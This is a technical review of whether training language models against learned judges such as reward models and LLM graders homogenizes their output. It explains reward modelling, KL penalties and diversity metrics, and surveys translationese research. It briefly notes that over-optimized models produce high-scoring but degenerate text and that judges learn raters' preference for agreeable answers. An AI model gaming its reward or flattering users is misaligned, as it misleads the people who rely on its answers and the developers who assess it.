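# Does Optimizing Against Learned Quality Judges Homogenize Language and Style?

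## What a learned quality judge is and how models are trained against one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then tune them to give answers that people would rate as good. People can't read every answer a model writes during tuning, so developers train a second model, a learned quality judge, to predict those ratings and do much of the scoring. Many researchers suspect that tuning against such judges causes homogenization, a fall in the variety of a set of texts.

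Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time and collected fifty answers from each. Although the request has no obvious limit on good answers, a great many of the responses read as paraphrases of each other. The largest group compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The team then took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and measured how close in meaning each model's fifty answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, and when asked for a motto about success, wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

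Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers and in 90.2% of a set of 2,150 answers shared by the original team. But they disputed the original description of the answers because they found no second big cluster, only a long tail of rarer comparisons (a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier). Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Some of the similarity in meaning comes from answering the same request, since even pairs of answers with different ideas passed the 0.8 mark 20% to 32% of the time. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unknown how many of fifty human writers would also have chosen the river.

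### From comparisons to a score

The standard judge for chatbots is the reward model, which is trained on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Rating forms often let people mark how strongly they prefer it, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers usually reduce the mark to a plain choice before training. The two answers are then labeled "chosen" and "rejected". These labels are only relative, since one answer is chosen even when both are wrong or both are excellent.

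The reward model is typically a language model with a small addition at the end, so that it puts out a single number for each answer, the reward. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Suppose the reward model gives a river metaphor 1.5 and a pickpocket metaphor 0.5. The gap is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% chance that a rater chooses the river. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose the river and 1.31 if the rater chose the pickpocket. After each comparison, training adjusts the model to make the loss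 a little smaller. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer the river, the gap settles at about 1.

Lambert points out that only the gap between rewards counts, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Two other things matter more for variety. The 27 raters who preferred the pickpocket shrink the gap but don't change the order, so the river still scores higher every time. This kind of reward model also scores one answer at a time, so the fiftieth river gets the same score as the first.

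The scores also reflect the raters' biases. Lambert lists several that researchers have documented, including preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that agree with the person asking.

### Other learned judges

In machine translation, the learned judges are metrics such as COMET. These take a sentence, a machine translation of it and usually a human translation for comparison, and predict the score a human assessor would give the machine translation. Older metrics, which were not learned, counted the words and phrases that the machine translation shared with the human one.

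Developers can also ask a capable language model to do the grading. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of grading instructions whose criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, with a warning against favoring an answer for its length or position. Although creativity is a criterion, the grader compares only two answers at a time, so it cannot detect that a clever image has already appeared in many other answers.

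For open-ended tasks, the grader now often works from a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for each prompt. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as increasingly the default approach, and cautions that the reward then inherits the grader's quirks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large Chinese model whose developers gave up single-number reward models altogether. Instead, they had the model being trained grade answers against rubrics itself, and trained it to grade better at the same time.

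A learned judge is unnecessary when a program can check the output, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward.

### Where the judge comes into training

After its first phase of training, a language model is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. All later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers and nothing scores the answers it writes itself.

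Preference tuning comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In the classic form, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO involves a learned judge only if the judge picked the better answer in the pair. Many pipelines finish with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

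Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and gives an example from Tülu 3, an open model. After SFT, the model explained reinforcement learning from human feedback in four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, it covered much the same content with a numbered list, bold labels, and separate headings for applications and challenges.

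Most companies publish little about how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually complete. The institute also released a copy of the model from the end of each training stage, so outsiders can measure how the variety of its output changes from one stage to the next. The family has a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

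| Stage | Think | Instruct | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 2.3 million answers, mainly from two other models | About 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources | Does not score the model's answers |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs, each with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model | About 260,000 pairs, roughly half of them strong-and-weak pairs | Picks the winner in about half of the Instruct pairs |
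| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | About 172,000 prompts | Scores the chat prompts: about a fifth for Think, under a third for Instruct |

The judge has a smaller role in this process than the phrase "learning from human feedback" suggests. For the Think pairs, the developers took one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion, and labeled the larger model's answer as chosen without grading either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Instruct version includes 125,000 pairs made this way and 125,000 judged by a GPT model. In the reinforcement learning stage, automatic checks grade answers to mathematics, code and formatting prompts, while a language model scores each chat answer from 0 to 1. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos,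 Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks diversity through these stages and describes the rewards in the last one as verifiable, which is true for most of the prompts but not for the chat ones.

The stages are harder to separate than the table implies, because the models that supplied the SFT answers had already been through post-training. A new model can therefore learn a judge's preferences from those answers, even though no judge scores anything during SFT.

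### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the language model. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chatbots often use related techniques. In rejection sampling, developers instead fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, so it learns to write more like them.

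Selection alone can change the mix of answers a lot, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a model uses a river metaphor in 40% of its drafts, and the judge always scores those drafts highest. If the user gets the highest-scoring of four drafts (n = 4), the answer lacks a river metaphor only when all four drafts do, which happens about 13% of the time. Selection has raised the share of answers with a river metaphor from 40% to about 87%.

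Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A model trained too hard to raise its score may start to write high-scoring text that reads badly; Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language and runs of special characters. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They keep a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model, most often the one after SFT, as the reference model. Training then maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

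Suppose training moves the same model from 40% rivers to 80%, where a river gets a reward of 1.5 and anything else gets 0.5. The average reward rises by 0.4, and the divergence is about 0.33. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.03, far less than the gain in reward. Raising β to 2 makes the penalty 0.67, which outweighs the gain.

The penalty is also asymmetric. It is large when the tuned model often writes text that the reference model would hardly ever write, but small when the tuned model stops writing text that the reference model would have written. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, and one explanation of homogenization starts from it. Not every developer keeps the penalty. *Olmo 3* omits it and describes this as common practice in recent work of its type.

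### Four things called homogenization

Researchers use the one word for at least four different findings, and a good part of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

- **Within a prompt:** one model gives similar answers when it gets the same request again and again. Jiang and colleagues call this intra-model repetition.
- **Across prompts:** one model's answers to different requests resemble each other, for instance because they all open the same way or share a layout.
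- **Across models:** different models give similar answers to the same request, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity.
- **Across human writers:** texts by different people grow more alike, perhaps because the people use the same models.

Any of these can rise without the others. A model could give the same reply every time it gets a particular prompt, while its replies to different prompts vary as much as the prompts do. A model could also give a new idea every time but always format it as five bullet points. If each of 25 models always used one metaphor, different from the others', each model's answers would be repetitive but the pooled answers would still contain 25 metaphors. The comparison of twelve topics by Schaeffer and colleagues shows a faint sign of this difference between single models and the pool. Time was the least varied topic within single models but only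 the third least varied once they pooled all the models' answers.

The variety of a model's output does not determine its effect on the variety of human writing. A model with a wider range than any single author could still make a thousand authors more alike if its range is narrower than theirs combined, while a very repetitive model has little effect on people's prose if they use it only to check spelling. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered variety both within and across prompts, and others in which people who wrote or brainstormed with a tuned model produced more similar work. The first experiments concern model output and the second concern work people produced with a model's help, so neither effect can be inferred from the other.

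There are four possible explanations for why tuned models sound alike, and more than one could be right. The first is that raising a score mathematically concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, whatever the judge has learned. The second is that raters may favor familiar text when quality is equal (typicality bias), and the judges learn to do the same. The third is that supervised fine-tuning on answers from a few sources has already removed much of the variety before the judge is used. The fourth is that tuned models vary less mainly because they have stopped giving bad answers.

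## How variety in language is measured

Text has no natural unit for measuring variety. *Beyond One Output* (2026) found that practitioners often spoke of the "diversity" of a model's outputs but had no common way to define it. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido, and the practitioner wasn't sure whether that made the stories similar.

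Most measures deal with either form (the wording) or content (the ideas). *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) illustrates the difference with two sets of answers to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything," "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The other includes "Not much," "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful." The wording varies in both sets, but all five answers in the second have the same meaning.

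### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). "The dog saw the cat" has four types and five tokens, so its TTR is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" keep recurring while new words appear less often. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, calculated the TTR for the French half of nearly 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. Those sentences contain about 131,000 different words, yet their TTR is only 0.003. Comparing TTRs is therefore fair only when the texts are about the same length.

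The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words it takes for the TTR to fall to a fixed threshold, usually 0.72. A program updates the TTR after each word and, when it reaches the threshold, starts a new count from the next word. The average for the French parliamentary text is about 119 words. Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, give MTLD more weight than TTR because it was stable across text lengths in earlier tests. But it is a poor guide to how similar a model's answers are, because each new count ignores the words that came before it. Fifty identical copies of a varied 500-word answer, joined end to end, would score about the same as one copy.

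Yule's K measures how often words repeat:

K = 10,000 × (Σ i²Vᵢ − N) / N²

Here N is the number of words in the text, Vᵢ is the number of different words that occur i times, and Σ sums over all values of i. K is about 10,000 times the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same, so a high K means a repetitive text. Some researchers report a reversed version, Yule's I, which is V² / (Σ i²Vᵢ − V), where V is the number of different words. Vanmassenhove and colleagues describe both versions as less sensitive to length than TTR, which is true of K. In a long text, however, Yule's I is close to TTR² divided by the chance of a match, so it also falls as the text gets longer.

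For sets of model outputs, the usual lexical measure is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in the whole set by the total number. Researchers often average the result for n from 1 to 5. Because the count pools all the outputs, one answer that repeats itself can lower the score as much as two answers that resemble each other. Distinct-n also falls with length, which led to an expectation-adjusted version (EAD):

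EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ))

The adjusted score divides U, the number of different n-grams, by the average number of different items that T random draws from V equally likely items would produce. T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100,000 n-grams, that average is about 43,000, so the adjusted score is more than twice the plain score, U/T. Karouzos and colleagues use this version. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) instead raises the vocabulary size to the power n. For two-word runs, this makes V 2.5 billion and the average almost exactly 100,000, so the adjusted score is nearly the same as the plain one. Two papers can therefore report very different numbers under the same name.

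Other measures describe how the uses of a single word are spread across its forms, which matters in languages where words take many forms. If pᵢ is the share of uses that take form i, Shannon diversity is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and Simpson's index is D = Σ pᵢ². The parliamentary text contains 93,774 uses of *président*, 2,029 of *présidents*, 1,490 of the feminine *présidente* and 8 of *présidentes*. For these counts, H is 0.181 and D is 0.930. In the output of a neural translation system, *présidente* fell to 617 uses and *présidentes* disappeared, so H dropped to 0.139 and D rose to 0.947.

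Vanmassenhove and colleagues print the formula for Simpson's index as 1/Σ pᵢ², but the values they report are Σ pᵢ², so lower values mean more variety. The printed formula gives an "effective number" of forms, which would be 4 if all four forms were equally common and is 1.08 here. Vanmassenhove and colleagues also average only over words that appear in at least two forms, so a word that has lost all but one of its forms drops out of the average instead of counting as a loss of variety.

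### Comparing meanings

None of these counts can detect that two different sentences express the same idea. Measures of semantic diversity start by turning each output into an embedding, a long list of numbers from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. For K outputs, the mean pairwise distance is:

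D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs)

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, used the same average without subtracting it from 1. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) turned that average into a diversity score and found that models with better results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to score lower on diversity (a correlation of −0.59). Such scores depend on the embedding model, so they aren't directly comparable between papers that use different ones.

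An average distance also says little about how the outputs are grouped. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different outputs, does better here. A program puts the similarities of all K outputs in a K-by-K table, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues, numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the similarity is spread. The score applies Shannon's formula to the eigenvalues λᵢ:

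Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to K, the number of outputs, when they are all unrelated. Suppose four outputs form two pairs, with outputs identical within each pair and unrelated across pairs. The mean distance is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 2. If every output instead has a similarity of one third to every other, the mean distance is still 0.67, but the Vendi score is 3.46. Karouzos and colleagues note that their Vendi scores and mean distances come from the same similarity table, so agreement between the two isn't independent evidence.

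Embeddings can place "the drug works" close to "the drug doesn't work" because both are about the same thing. Contradiction-based diversity instead uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The similarity of a pair is the first probability minus the second, averaged over both directions, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs. Diversity is near 0 when the outputs imply each other, near 1 when they neither imply nor contradict each other, and above 1 when they mostly contradict each other. Because the classifiers are trained on single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order may therefore score as dissimilar. Confused output can also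 raise the score, and Karouzos and colleagues could not distinguish it from a real range of opinions.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measure variety without embeddings in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They give a base model several answers in a row and measure how hard the last one is for the model to predict, in bits per byte of text. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. They then multiply this number by a measure of how plausible each answer is on its own, since random characters would otherwise score highest. The result depends on the base model. With GPT-2, which is small and old, a set of coherent answers scored higher than a scrambled set, as intended (0.26 against 0.19). With the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the coherent set scored lower (0.19 against 0.29), apparently because that model detected a pattern behind the scrambling.

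### The measures on one small example

"Hours flow past us like moving water" uses the same image as "Time is a river that never stops" in new words, while "Time is a pickpocket that never stops" uses a new image in almost the same words. Suppose an embedding model scores their similarity to the river sentence at 0.8 and 0.4, respectively.

Each pair contains 14 words and 12 two-word runs. In the river-and-water pair, nothing repeats. In the river-and-pickpocket pair, six words occur twice, so only 8 of the words and 8 of the two-word runs are distinct. Yule's K for that pair is 10,000 × (26 − 14) / 196, or 612.

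The table for the river-and-water pair has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. Their Shannon entropy is 0.325, which makes the pair's Vendi score e to the power 0.325, or about 1.38. Two unrelated outputs would have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and a score of 2.

| Measure | River and water | River and pickpocket |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 1.00 | 0.57 |
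| Distinct two-word runs | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Yule's K (higher is more repetitive) | 0 | 612 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Vendi score (from 1 to 2) | 1.38 | 1.84 |

The first pair gets the highest possible score for variety on the word counts but scores lower than the second on the measures of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar split in practice: during post-training, the lexical variety of Olmo 3's answers held steady or rose while their semantic variety fell.

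### Structure and style

"Grief is a harbor that slowly empties" has the same sequence of word classes as the river sentence: noun, verb, article, noun, pronoun, adverb, verb. The two sentences have little in common in meaning and share only small words. Researchers call a recurring sequence of word classes a syntactic template. To find templates, a program labels each word with its class and looks for label sequences that recur across a set of texts. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Some sequences are common in all English, so the rate means little unless it is compared with the rate in human texts of the same kind.

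Standard embeddings are also weak on style, and partly by design. A good embedding of meaning puts "The results were poor" close to "Honestly? Pretty bad results," which removes the very difference a student of style cares about. Style embeddings come from models with a different training goal, typically to place passages by the same author close together even when their subjects differ. The variance of a set of K texts is then:

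Variance = (1/K) × Σ |eᵢ − ē|²

Here eᵢ is the style embedding of text i, ē is the average embedding, and the bars stand for distance. If all embeddings have length 1, the variance is (K − 1)/K times the mean pairwise distance. So only the embedding model is new, and the result depends on how well that model separates style from topic. This separation is hard to learn because authors tend to return to their favorite subjects. A fall in variance also doesn't show which habit has spread, such as longer sentences, more lists or a warmer tone.

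### Agreement with human judgment

Tevet and Berant tested measures of variety on sets of responses whose variety they controlled. They asked crowd workers to write five different responses to a prompt, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. A good measure should separate the sets of different ideas from the sets of rephrasings. The table lists the best accuracy each measure achieved using a single cutoff on its score. Guessing would give 50%.

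| | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by other people | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |

People did best, though on replies the embeddings came within two points. Tevet and Berant also built a harder collection in which distinct n-grams carry no information. On that collection, Khoriaty and colleagues report 76% to 85% for sentence embeddings and 63% to 79% for their own measure. They chose the measure's formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so even its figures may be somewhat too high.

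Most studies also face a harder task than telling five ideas from five rephrasings of one idea. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared n-grams, embeddings and scores from a language model judge on 5,809 sets of ten responses. All three measures led to the same conclusions about which methods produced more varied output. They agreed much less on individual outputs, with the least agreement between the judge and the n-grams. The n-gram measures were already near their maximum when the judge gave a set 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to 5. N-grams may therefore show that a model has badly collapsed, but they hardly distinguish a fairly varied set from a very varied one.

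Low quality can bias human ratings of variety. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave low variety ratings to sets of bad responses, even very different ones, so they had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) may have found the same bias. Three people rated sets of five stories from each of three models, and one model did worse on variety in their ratings than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that raters hesitate to call poor stories diverse, which would be a reason to take quality into account when measuring variety. Its learned diversity score matched the human ranking better than cosine distance did, but three models make a small test.

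### NoveltyBench

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) based the measure in *NoveltyBench* on human judgment. They labeled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different, where "different" means that someone who had seen one answer would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names count as equivalent, as do answers that differ only in style, tone or length. The team then trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs to make the same decision.

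To be scored, a model gives ten answers to a prompt, and a classifier sorts them into groups. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and the answer joins the first group that matches or starts a new one if none does. The number of groups is the score, distinct₁₀. On 1,100 prompts, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. Smaller models scored higher, with 6.74 for Llama 3.2 at one billion parameters, against 3.20 for Llama 3.1 at 405 billion. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

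For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers shown in the paper. The eight worked or studied at the same institution, so their answers probably varied less than those of people in general.

The weak point is the classifier, whose accuracy is given as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix, on a test of only 100 pairs. Errors can also add up, because each new answer is compared with every existing group and a single false match keeps it from being counted as new. If the classifier wrongly matched one in five pairs of different answers, at random, ten completely different answers would end up in five or six groups on average. Real errors are probably not random, since some answers, such as a Honda and a Tesla,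 are hard to confuse, but false matches can still lower the count most for the most varied sets.

A second score, utility, credits each new answer for its quality, gives repeats no credit, and gives later answers less weight. The quality ratings come from a reward model, so the score depends partly on a learned judge. This is a drawback in a study of whether such judges narrow language.

### What can distort a comparison

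Length affects other measures besides word counts. Text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so Khoriaty and colleagues cut all answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes before scoring them. They had to drop 111 of their 300 prompts because some answers were too short. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results, because answers to grade-school mathematics problems and to questions about common misconceptions were about equally long (137 and 142 words) but differed widely in semantic variety (0.13 and 0.26). However, these figures are averages over all 13 models, so they can't show whether models from different training stages wrote answers of different lengths to the same question.

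Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Tevet and Berant varied it from 0.2 to 1.2 and found that it correlated more strongly with distinct n-grams (0.76 to 0.91) than with human ratings of variety (0.69 to 0.81). They conclude that temperature mainly changes form. At low temperature, a model asked to finish a story about a fire kept writing "It was a fire." At high temperature, it produced broken sentences such as "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Karouzos and colleagues ran all models at 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. The base model's semantic variety was 11% lower and its lexical variety 18% lower than under its recommended settings. The comparison doesn't isolate temperature, because it also changed a second setting that limits the choice to the most likely words.

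The format of the prompt often differs between the models being compared. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain text but gave the tuned versions the same prompts in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. This is normal practice, but Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that the template itself reduces variety. Instructions can also affect variety. Zhang and colleagues gained little variety by rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original. But when they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight people. A low score from repeated sampling therefore doesn't show that a model can't produce other answers.

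The choice of human baseline can change whether a model appears more or less varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match by the same chance for human answers. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the people. For outputs that are similar but not identical, the paper uses average similarity instead. Compared with human answers to three large surveys, three of four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 before any further training. Compared with human solutions to programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than the people.

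How repetitive a model looks also depends on whether it is compared with one person or many. As Zhang and colleagues observe, someone asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep naming the same one, while a population will name many. Ten samples from one model look repetitive beside answers from ten people, but perhaps not beside ten answers from one person.

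## Translationese and the shrinking vocabulary of machine translation

Translation scholars studied the narrowing of language decades before developers began tuning chatbots. Neither human translators nor early translation systems optimized their output against a learned judge, so any narrowing in it must have another cause.

### Proposed laws of translated text

In 1986 the linguist Martin Gellerstam studied novels translated from English into Swedish and used the word translationese for the features that set them apart from novels originally written in Swedish. Fu and Nederhof (2021), in *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation*, describe translationese as the "fingerprints" that a source text leaves on its translation. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites one of Gellerstam's examples, the English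 habit of pairing an adjective with a generic noun, and adds that translationese isn't generally a sign of a poor translation.

In the 1990s Mona Baker proposed four "universals", tendencies that all translations would share whatever the languages or the type of text.

| Universal | Claim about translations | What a researcher might count |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | They use plainer words and sentences | Type-token ratio, word length |
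| Explicitation | They spell out what could stay implicit | The optional "that" in "she said that he left" |
| Normalization | They keep to conventional wording | Coinages, stock phrases |
| Levelling out | They resemble each other more than originals do | The spread of any feature across texts |

Of the translation universals, only levelling out describes homogenization directly, because it concerns how much texts differ from each other. The others concern the average translation. For example, a thousand translations could each have a small vocabulary and still share few words.

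Gideon Toury proposed two laws of translation. Under the law of growing standardization, translators replace unusual features of a text with options commonly used in the target language. Under the law of interference, features of the source text carry over into the translation. When an English text is translated into Swedish, standardization makes the translation more typically Swedish, while interference makes it more like English. A researcher who can appeal to either law after the fact can therefore explain almost any result.

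The French theorist Antoine Berman called the loss of lexical richness in translation "quantitative impoverishment". He thought translators could reduce it but not avoid it. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) took up his phrase and asked whether machine translation makes the loss worse.

### What the corpora showed

Corpus studies supported at least some of Baker's list, according to Kruger's *A corpus-based study of the mediation effect in translated and edited language*. But most published translations have also been edited, and perhaps anyone who reworks a text makes it plainer and more explicit. In 2012 Kruger tested this possibility on 1.2 million words of English in three parts: translations from Afrikaans, professionally edited originals, and the same originals before editing. Bisiada's *Universals of editing and translation* describes the corpus in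 detail. Kruger counted features such as optional "that", contractions, coinages, stock phrases and lexical diversity. If reworking were the cause, the translations and the edited originals should have shared traits that the unedited originals lacked. She found almost no such shared effect, but she did find an effect specific to translation.

Bisiada repeated part of the test in German and added unedited translations, which corpora seldom include. He compared unedited translations of 27 *Harvard Business Review* articles, the same translations after magazine editors had edited them, and 27 edited articles originally written in German.

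| | Unedited translations | Edited translations | German originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words in a 500-word stretch | About 405 | About 410 | About 415 |
| Words per sentence | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| One-off words missing from a large reference corpus, per 10,000 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 18.5 |
| Common three-word phrases, per 1,000 words | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The vocabulary figures fit simplification, but the gap was small and no longer statistically significant after the editors' changes. Sentence length did not fit, because the translations had longer sentences and earlier work by Sara Laviosa had led researchers to expect shorter ones. The evidence on normalization was mixed. The translators used more stock phrases and far fewer invented words such as *Lächelanordnungen* ("orders to smile"), but the originals scored higher on one measure of how strongly neighboring words are associated.

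*The effects of editorial intervention*, which compares English originals before and after editing, found that editors changed features linked to simplification, explicitation and conventional wording. A corpus of published translations thus mixes the translator's habits with the editor's. The editors, who are quality judges of a kind, also raised lexical diversity, so a push for quality doesn't have to shrink vocabulary.

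Bisiada's figures give little support to levelling out. The rate of unusual words varied much more among the originals than among the unedited translations (a standard deviation of 18.2 against 4.1), and Bisiada links this to authors' individual styles. But the originals also contained nearly four times as many unusual words. Relative to the average rate, the standard deviations were similar (0.98 for the originals and 0.85 for the translations).

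Koppel and Ordan showed in 2011 that a classifier can easily tell translations from originals and can even identify the source language. So English translated from French differs systematically from English translated from German, and interference may make a mixed set of translations more varied. Fu and Nederhof list Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015) among the computational studies that support some of the universals, but the evidence does not appear to support all of them.

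### Machine translation before language models

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way trained three kinds of system to translate from English into French and Spanish. One was phrase-based, meaning that it joins translations of short phrases learned from its data. The other two were neural networks, one with an older recurrent design and one a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The training data came from the European Parliament collection described earlier. They then had each system translate the English sentences it had trained on, so that unfamiliar material couldn't explain a loss of vocabulary.

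The 2021 study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues reran this experiment with two changes. The neural systems now worked with pieces of words, so they could build rare words they had not stored whole. The team also masked any word the phrase-based system could not translate, because that system would otherwise copy the English word and appear to have a richer vocabulary. The table gives the results for French, with TTR multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns show MTLD, which reflects variety over short stretches of text.

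| | TTR, 2019 | TTR, 2021 | MTLD, 2019 | MTLD, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 2.93 | 3.02 | 127 | 119 |
| Phrase-based | 2.64 | 1.79 | 118 | 112 |
| Recurrent | 0.87 | 1.56 | 109 | 105 |
| Transformer | 1.09 | 2.07 | 121 | 116 |

In 2019 the neural systems seemed to do very badly. The Transformer's output lacked roughly 88,000 of the about 131,000 different words in the human French, while the phrase-based system's output lacked 45,000. Much of that difference came from the setup. The phrase-based system's English translation of the Spanish data contained 118,362 different words, more than the 113,692 in the human English, probably because it copied Spanish words. After the two changes, the Transformer kept more of the vocabulary than the phrase-based system did.

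Even so, the Transformer's TTR was 31% below that of the human text, while its MTLD was only 3% lower. The drops differ because most of the loss was among words that occur a few times in a million sentences, which a reader of any one page would hardly miss. Everyday vocabulary shifted modestly, with the thousand most common words making up 79.8% of the human French and 82.0% of the Transformer's. The share of words outside the top two thousand fell from 13.6% to 11.8%.

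In the 2021 study, better translation went with a smaller loss of variety. For French, the three systems ranked in the same order on TTR as on BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a human translation. This counts against the view that quality and variety must trade off, though three systems from one laboratory can't settle the matter. The comparison with human text is also somewhat unfair, since each system's output is measured against the work of many parliamentary speakers and translators.

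The 2019 team also tested whether the loss deepens when machine output is used for training. They trained new systems on English that a machine had translated from French, paired with the original human French. The Transformer's TTR fell from 1.09 to 1.02, while the recurrent system's rose from 0.87 to 0.88. But these systems still learned to write French from human text, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model learns to write from another model's prose.

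### Post-editese

Translators now often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, a practice called post-editing. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, examined whether features of the machine's output remain after correction. He made six comparisons of translations from scratch, post-edited translations and raw machine output, covering five translation directions and using news and subtitles.

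Translations from scratch had the highest TTR every time, followed by post-edited texts and then raw output. The post-edited texts were 1.2% to 4.8% below the translations from scratch, and the raw output was 2.9% to 10.9% below them. Toral concludes that post-editors restore some variety but that the machine draft influences their choices. He calls the result "an exacerbated translationese".

Some of the comparisons are shaky. Volunteers, who may not have been professionals, translated the subtitles from scratch, while professionals did the post-editing. In one news collection, the human translators worked from Czech and the machines from German, English or Spanish. The Chinese-to-English news collection has neither problem, and there the post-edited text scored 4.8% lower for variety than the translation from scratch. Toral acknowledges that lower variety isn't always a fault. In a technical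 manual, for example, it helps if each part has only one name.

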